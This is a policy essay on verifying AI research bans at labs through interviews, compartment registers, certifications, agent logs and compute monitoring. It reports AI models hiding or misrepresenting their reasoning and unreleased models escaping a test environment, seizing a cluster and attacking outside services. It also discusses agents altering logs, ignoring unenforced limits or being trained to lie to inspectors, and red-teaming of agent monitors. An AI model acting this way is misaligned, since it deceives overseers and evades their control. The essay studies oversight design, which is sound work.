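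Requests for records can also expose the person who supplied the lead. If an inspector asks about an unnamed list of nine people, the lab may work out that the security administrator mentioned it. OpenAI has reportedly narrowed down the possible sources of press leaks in a similar way. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a case collection from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes a custom version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. Security staff gave it news articles, and it helped them identify who had had access to the leaked information.

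An inspector could make this harder by requesting every access list from that quarter instead of one. Baker and colleagues propose a similar precaution for whistleblowers. Labs would regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control, and every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had more to say.

### Whether staff would talk

Leads are useful only if people will mention them, and staff at AI companies have been telling journalists about matters their employers would rather keep private. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, reported on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with them. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, and that some insiders wanted the companies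 to stop training new models altogether. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

OpenAI had dismissed three researchers less than two months earlier, but some people evidently still talked. They were not revealing a hidden project, since both companies had already published mathematical results from unreleased models. The disagreements about those models also seem to have been widely known inside the companies.

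AIWI followed anonymous disclosures more systematically. It selected 30 cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 related to AI safety. Each of the 16 involved from one to more than 30 insiders. The largest group, data-labelling workers at xAI, described illegal requests that users had made to its chatbot. Like the technician at Vector, they could report what they had seen without knowing the company's plans. In another case, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety tests from months to days.

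None of the 16 cases exposed a secret research project. The closest is probably Meta engineers' account of problems with Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased model. In a few cases the sources were government officials instead of lab staff. AIWI's *Case Studies* is based on public information, which AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm. OpenAI accounts for six cases and xAI for five, but staff elsewhere are not necessarily less candid. Other companies may have had less to report or attracted less attention from journalists.

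Some researchers can speak out because their employers need them. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great leverage over executives. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. This leverage depends on researchers being scarce and necessary. If agents did most of the research, a lab could more easily do without a researcher who spoke out.

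Research on whistleblowers is less encouraging about people who know only part of a story. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing when they reported it. At least 90% were insiders, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

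That may be a reason to hold interviews. Someone who knows only that a cluster was unavailable is unlikely to contact a regulator, but might mention it to an inspector who asks. Beri and Baker studied people who came forward, not people who answered questions, so their cases cannot show whether interviews would work. Their results suggest that many people who know about wrongdoing did not take part in it. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers were complicit, so most were bystanders, as were the people who exposed the three scandals in Grimes's model.

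At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43%. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. An inspector who talks to staff regularly might hear from some whistleblowers sooner.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample includes only successful reports and favours famous ones. It therefore doesn't show how many projects stayed hidden, and neither do the AIWI cases or the sources in Axios.

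Dragonfly has the same limitation, but it shows that a large organisation can fail to keep even a small project secret. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) estimates that only about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees (0.35%) worked on it. If nobody else had known, and candour had been 0.3, twenty random interviews would have had about a 2% chance of exposing the project. Yet the press exposed it within two years of its first group meetings, and Gallagher pieced together a chart of its leadership from what several well-placed sources told him. Evidently, a few people who know part of an organisation's structure can help an outsider map much of it.

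### Where leads run out

Staff outside a secret project get leads about it through its contact with the rest of the lab. A project at a separate covert site may have almost no such contact, and the lab's remaining staff could report only that some colleagues had left.

Departures are a weak clue, since people leave labs all the time. Suppose 60 of the lab's 400 staff leave in an ordinary year and inspectors can trace nine in ten of them, leaving six unaccounted for. If ten more left for a covert site, that number would rise to sixteen, which might be worth investigating. But a government running the site could give each recruit a plausible job on paper. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could also interview researchers and people close to them, and look for secret hiring or chip rentals in financial data. Those methods do not depend on anyone at the declared lab knowing about the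 site.

A very small project inside a lab can be nearly as hard to find. One manager with a few agents and sixteen chips needs no access list and can run the experiments under an existing budget. Nobody else loses enough chips to notice. In the example of the three employees, the scheduler and the administrator would then have nothing odd to report to the inspector. The model tester might still notice a gain, but only if the manager used the new method on a model that other people test.

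Cover stories are a different problem because they stop people from finding a fact odd. Suppose the manager had told the scheduler that the cluster was for a government customer, and had told the administrator that the nine people were handling that customer's contract. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator with enough compartmentalization and loyal staff might get every accomplice to lie, but here the manager would hardly need accomplices. The scheduler and the administrator would both repeat the story in good faith, and the inspector might discover that it was false only by asking the customer.

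## Rules that would prevent an organisation from having no informed witness

An agreement could require every lab to make sure that someone knows what research the lab is doing, and to keep records that inspectors can read when nobody can explain the work. Inspectors would then not have to rely on whatever staff happened to know.

A lab can lack an informed witness for different reasons, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about another. So few people may know about a project that an inspector can't find any of them. The people who supervise AI agents may know that a project exists without understanding it. Or a manager may have deliberately kept staff ignorant. A rule requiring one official to know about every project would give inspectors someone easy to find, but that official might understand a new optimiser no better than the supervisor who briefed them.

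Honest labs have reason to want such rules too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an organisation can give a credible account of what a known team is doing, but has great difficulty showing that no other team exists. Inspectors therefore usually start from a declaration of specific claims they can check, and look separately for anything it leaves out. Most of the rules below work the same way.

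### Someone with a duty to know

The simplest rule would require each lab to appoint an official who may enter every compartment and must know what each one is for. If only four of the illustrative lab's 400 staff know about a banned optimiser project, twenty random interviews have about a 6% chance of exposing it. One interview with a fully briefed official has a 30% chance, at the usual candour of 0.3. If the official denies that the lab is doing restricted research, the inspector's suspicion falls from 10% to 7.2%. An agreement could try to make the official more candid, perhaps by forbidding the lab to dismiss them without the inspectors' consent. If that doubled their candour to 0.6, a denial would lower the suspicion from 10% to 4.3%.

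The rule also makes "I don't know" more informative, because an official who said this would be admitting to not having done the job, while an engineer could say it without having done anything wrong. Under a duty to know, inspectors would only have to show that the official never asked, whereas a court applying the doctrine of wilful blindness has to find that someone took deliberate steps to avoid a fact.

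Managers could still keep the official away from a project, as Google reportedly did with its privacy and security teams during Dragonfly. Other staff would therefore need a matching duty to tell the official what they are working on. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher cites the order as a way for leaders to signal that compliance matters, but such an order also gathers scattered knowledge in one place.

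The US Congress faced a similar problem with company accounts, because executives could blame fraud on subordinates and claim to have known nothing. It responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, based on their knowledge, it is not misleading. They must also take responsibility for internal controls designed so that material information "is made known to such officers by others" in the company, evaluate those controls within the 90 days before the report, and tell the auditors about any fraud involving management, however small.

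Section 906 adds criminal penalties. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum penalties are $5 million and twenty years.

An agreement could require the head of an AI lab to sign a similar certificate each quarter, stating that the lab is doing no restricted research. The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" would weaken it, because an executive who had told agents to make training cheaper and had read nothing they produced could sign truthfully. The duty to maintain controls is more useful, because inspectors can test it without proving what the executive knew. They could ask which experiments the controls had brought to the executive's attention that quarter.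 An empty list from a heavily automated lab would be suspicious, as would a year without any accidental discoveries.

Scher's version spreads the responsibility more widely by having labs periodically submit statements from several independent employees, for instance five or more from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way or planned. Scher considers this cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Five signatories drawn at random from the illustrative lab would have a 41% chance of including someone who knew about a project if 40 people knew, but only a 5% chance if four did. A lab that chose the signatories could pick five who knew nothing about the project and would sign honestly.

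The statements would be more useful if signatories had to make inquiries first and list whom they had asked and which compartments they could not enter. An honest signatory who wrote "I was refused access to two compartments" would give the inspector a lead without knowing anything about the research. Signatories would also need to understand what the agreement bans. Scher suggests teaching researchers the rules and how to report violations, much as American defence contractors must train cleared staff to recognise insider threats.

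### Opening the compartments

A lab with formal compartments needs a register of them to run its own security. An agreement could give inspectors the right to see that register, including each compartment's purpose and members, and could make any unregistered compartment a violation, regardless of the work done in it.

If a lab had to register every compartment, inspectors could ask staff whether the ones they know about are on the register, which is much easier to answer than whether anyone is doing restricted research. For example, a security administrator who set up an access list for nine people without learning why could say whether the list is registered, even if she didn't know what the nine were working on. The register would have to include compartments for lawsuits and company takeovers, because otherwise the lab could claim that any missing compartment was one of these.

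A violating lab could register its optimiser project under a harmless description. Inspectors who then questioned all four members would have a 76% chance of exposing it. Most violators would probably leave the project off the register. But even if only one in ten listed it, inspectors who could question every member of every compartment would expose 7.6% of violators, slightly more than twenty random interviews would. The labs that left it off would rely on no administrator noticing that it was missing. The rule fails against a project that has no compartment, such as one manager working with a few agents.

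The register would also be a good document for employees to check. Baker and colleagues propose that staff privately compare their employer's declarations with what they know, on a supervised computer. The inspectors would take a digital fingerprint of the declaration on that computer, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. They could then compare fingerprints to make sure the lab had not shown its staff one account and the inspectors another. The two sides would also agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask, so that employees could tell the lab if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets.

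These checks help most when very few people know about a violation, but staff who believe a cover story would confirm that story. Harack and colleagues think access to personnel has severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state could keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation.

Inspectors could enter the compartments themselves instead of depending on employees. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors from the verification body inside selected high-risk organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations. A resident notices when a colleague stops coming to lunch and learns how the organisation's engineers talk, which would reduce the risk of mistaking ordinary jargon for a cover-up.

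Auditors at an AI lab would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can watch a control room and walk around the machinery. Most of what happens at an AI lab looks like people typing, and AI agents do much of the rest. Auditors would need clearance for every compartment, and enough expertise and AI tools of their own to follow the agents' work.

Some companies have already let outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risk to cover several companies. David Rein, a METR researcher, also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff had presumably been looking for such weaknesses too, so Rein's results suggest that a resident expert could learn things nobody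 at the lab knows. But these companies invited METR and could choose what it saw. They would be much less willing to admit auditors working for a rival government.

### Records for work that nobody understands

Opening a compartment to inspectors does not help much if the people inside cannot explain what their agents did. The inspectors then need a record of the work and someone who can read it.

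Scher proposes that high-risk labs register their research plans with the verification body, which would check them before work began. US ethics boards review research on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration does the same for clinical trials. Both processes are slow, but Scher thinks software could make reviews of AI research much faster. Registration would mainly stop labs from breaking the ban by accident, though it would also leave violators with fewer excuses. Scher concedes that its main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

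Agents can register plans too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an autonomous research agent that had to record its plans, and how it chose its topic, before running the experiments that relied on them. It also logged every human instruction, the evidence for each claim, and the request, response and cost of each call to a language model. A reviewer could regenerate the published numbers from these records without using AI. An inspector could use similar records to find when a permitted project became a banned one, even if the supervisor had never read them.

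The difficulty is that the agent kept these records itself, in its own directory. Its instructions also forbade it to read files from earlier runs, but no access control enforced this. Agents do not always respect such limits. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Such agents could presumably also alter logs stored on the cluster, and a manager with something to hide could do so even more easily.

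Labs could guard against this by sending inspectors a fingerprint of each day's logs, a code that reveals nothing about their contents. If an interview later gave the inspectors a reason to look at the logs for 3 March, the lab would hand them over and the inspectors would recalculate the code. A mismatch would mean that someone had changed the logs. Scher mentions a similar idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code. The method cannot reveal work that nobody logged, so inspectors would have to compare the logs with other records, such as those of whoever hosts the model the agents use.

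Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the text that passes through a large model for a month would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the logs could contain customers' medical data or state secrets as well as the lab's own research. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the data, storing it locally or deleting it after a few days. Deleting logs that quickly would make interviews much less useful, because a scheduler may not mention an odd reservation until months after it ended.

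Another of their suggestions, to keep a small random sample, would suit interviews better. If a lab kept 1% of its agents' exchanges and could not predict which ones, a project that took 500 exchanges would have a 99% chance of leaving at least one in the sample. But that exchange might be one of millions, so inspectors would still need software or a lead from an interview to find it.

An AI system that screened a lab's code, as Scher proposes, would raise some false alarms. Suppose a lab makes 10,000 changes to its code in a month, ten of which involve restricted research. If the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce nine correct warnings and about 100 false ones, which is few enough to investigate. An agreement could also require a member of staff to read each flagged change and explain it in writing, so that at least one person would understand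 it even if nobody had before.

Scher identifies two difficulties with automated review. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system reviews every change, and the system would have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the checks. A violator might find it simplest to keep the restricted code in a repository that the system does not review.

Monitoring the chips would help to expose such a repository, because a lab that hides an experiment's purpose from its staff still needs chips to run it. Software could scan everything that agents read and write for signs of restricted research, as AI companies already do to detect misuse by customers. Inspectors could also measure a data centre's electricity use and check whether the declared work accounts for it.

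If these measurements let inspectors account for the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 1%, a violator could still hide work on up to 1,000 chips. That is too few for a secret frontier training run but enough for about sixty experiments on sixteen chips each. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they say external sensors are best suited to cases where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of the computing goes undeclared. It does matter for small algorithmic experiments, because that fraction could be enough to run them.

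Inspectors could also question the agents, but an agent's account may be no more reliable than its written reasoning, and a lab could train it to give a false one.

### What current law requires

American states have begun to require some of these disclosures, though for a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues note that the framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

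New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks and for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. According to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and could be penalised up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

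None of these laws provides for treaty interviews in which foreign inspectors could question engineers, and none bans the research that an agreement would ban. But they do provide some of the groundwork. A published framework commits a company to specific claims that its staff could contradict, and an Illinois auditor will be an outsider with a legal reason to ask how the company works.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, since regulators could later use a false statement against them. That may be true of statements about safety tests, but a company hiding banned research would have a much stronger incentive to mislead. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the company's internal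 models and systems.

IFP wants Congress to pass a transparency law that covers automated AI research and protects whistleblowers. It also proposes a consortium of government and industry to build verification tools, including a fully verifiable data centre, and suggests using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If governments did this work before they agreed on any limits, inspectors would at least start with tools that had been tested.

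### What the rules would cost

The rules that help inspectors would also help spies. A spy could use a register of compartments to learn which project to target and whom to bribe, and the official who knows about every project would become the most valuable person to recruit. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and think it is the main political obstacle to some agreements.

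They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Iraq had already destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons, so a government can look guilty because it is protecting a different secret. An AI lab that refused to open its register might have equally innocent reasons.

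Inspectors can often verify compliance without seeing everything. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, negotiators worked out inspection rules that both governments could accept at highly sensitive sites. Nuclear inspectors have used techniques such as weighing an object, measuring its exterior or covering the parts they should not see. A lab could likewise keep its register on its own premises and give inspectors only a fingerprint of it each month. Inspectors would ask to see a particular entry only when an interview or a measurement gave them a reason. This would protect the lab until they had such a reason, but they could not notice something odd by browsing the register.

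Staff would lose privacy. Besides screening code, Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secured offices where phones are banned. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The measures could also make interviews less useful, because an employee whose every message is monitored may be less willing to talk to an inspector, even if the inspector's own organisation oversees the monitoring.

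Research would slow down too, including the permitted research that an agreement is supposed to protect. Writing a detailed plan for every experiment would be a heavy burden on a lab whose agents run thousands of them. In Anthropic's experiment on automated safety research, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. It would make more sense to register the goal, the limits and the chips available, and use the logs to establish what the agents did. But a looser plan would make it easier for agents to drift into restricted work.

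Registers, log fingerprints and employee checks seem to offer the most benefit for the burden they impose. Security-conscious labs already keep most of the necessary records, and inspectors would see little until they had a specific question. Resident auditors and full monitoring of what agents write would catch more, but rival governments would have to trust one another much more to accept them.

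### Secret data centres

These rules apply only to labs that inspectors know about, not to the secret data centres that Scher considers the hardest problem for verification. Such a site would have no registered compartments, resident auditors or certified reports, so finding it would depend mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Even perfect rules at declared labs could offer only limited reassurance, because they would not reveal violations at a secret site. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a country is breaking the agreement, split equally between its declared labs and a secret site. If the rules exposed every violation at the declared labs and inspectors found none, the inspector's estimate would fall only to 5.3%. Strict rules at declared labs might also push a determined government toward a secret site.

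A secret site would need a capable AI model, so Scher suggests preventing companies from developing models that can automate AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. But the leading labs already have models that do much of this work. The labs' security might stop ordinary criminals from stealing these models, but Scher doubts it would stop a well-resourced state.

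Rules at declared labs would still make a secret project less useful, because a violator would have to evade the monitoring of large clusters or build a second, much larger secret site to test an idea at scale. The table therefore describes how each rule works, and fails, at a lab that inspectors can visit.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Precedent | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with a duty to know | Too few informed people, arranged ignorance | 1973 order to CIA staff | Managers bypass the official |
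| Executive certification | Arranged ignorance | Sarbanes-Oxley sections 302 and 906 | Executives certify only what they know |
| Attestations from several divisions | Too few informed people | Sarbanes-Oxley | The lab picks signatories who know nothing |
| Register of compartments | Too few informed people, arranged ignorance | Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A tiny project needs no compartment |
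| Cleared inspectors and resident auditors | Too few informed people, arranged ignorance | US nuclear plants since 1978 | The lab or its government refuses clearance |
| Employee checks of declarations | Too few informed people | Whistleblower programmes | Staff believe a cover story |
| Pre-registered plans | Arranged ignorance | Ethics boards, clinical trials | Agents stray from the plan |
| Retained agent logs | Shallow understanding | Facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Nobody logs the restricted work |
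| Automated code review | Shallow understanding | Software that scans code for security flaws | The reviewer never receives the code |
| Monitoring of chip use | Too few informed people, arranged ignorance | Cloud providers' detection of cryptocurrency mining | The experiment is too small to notice |
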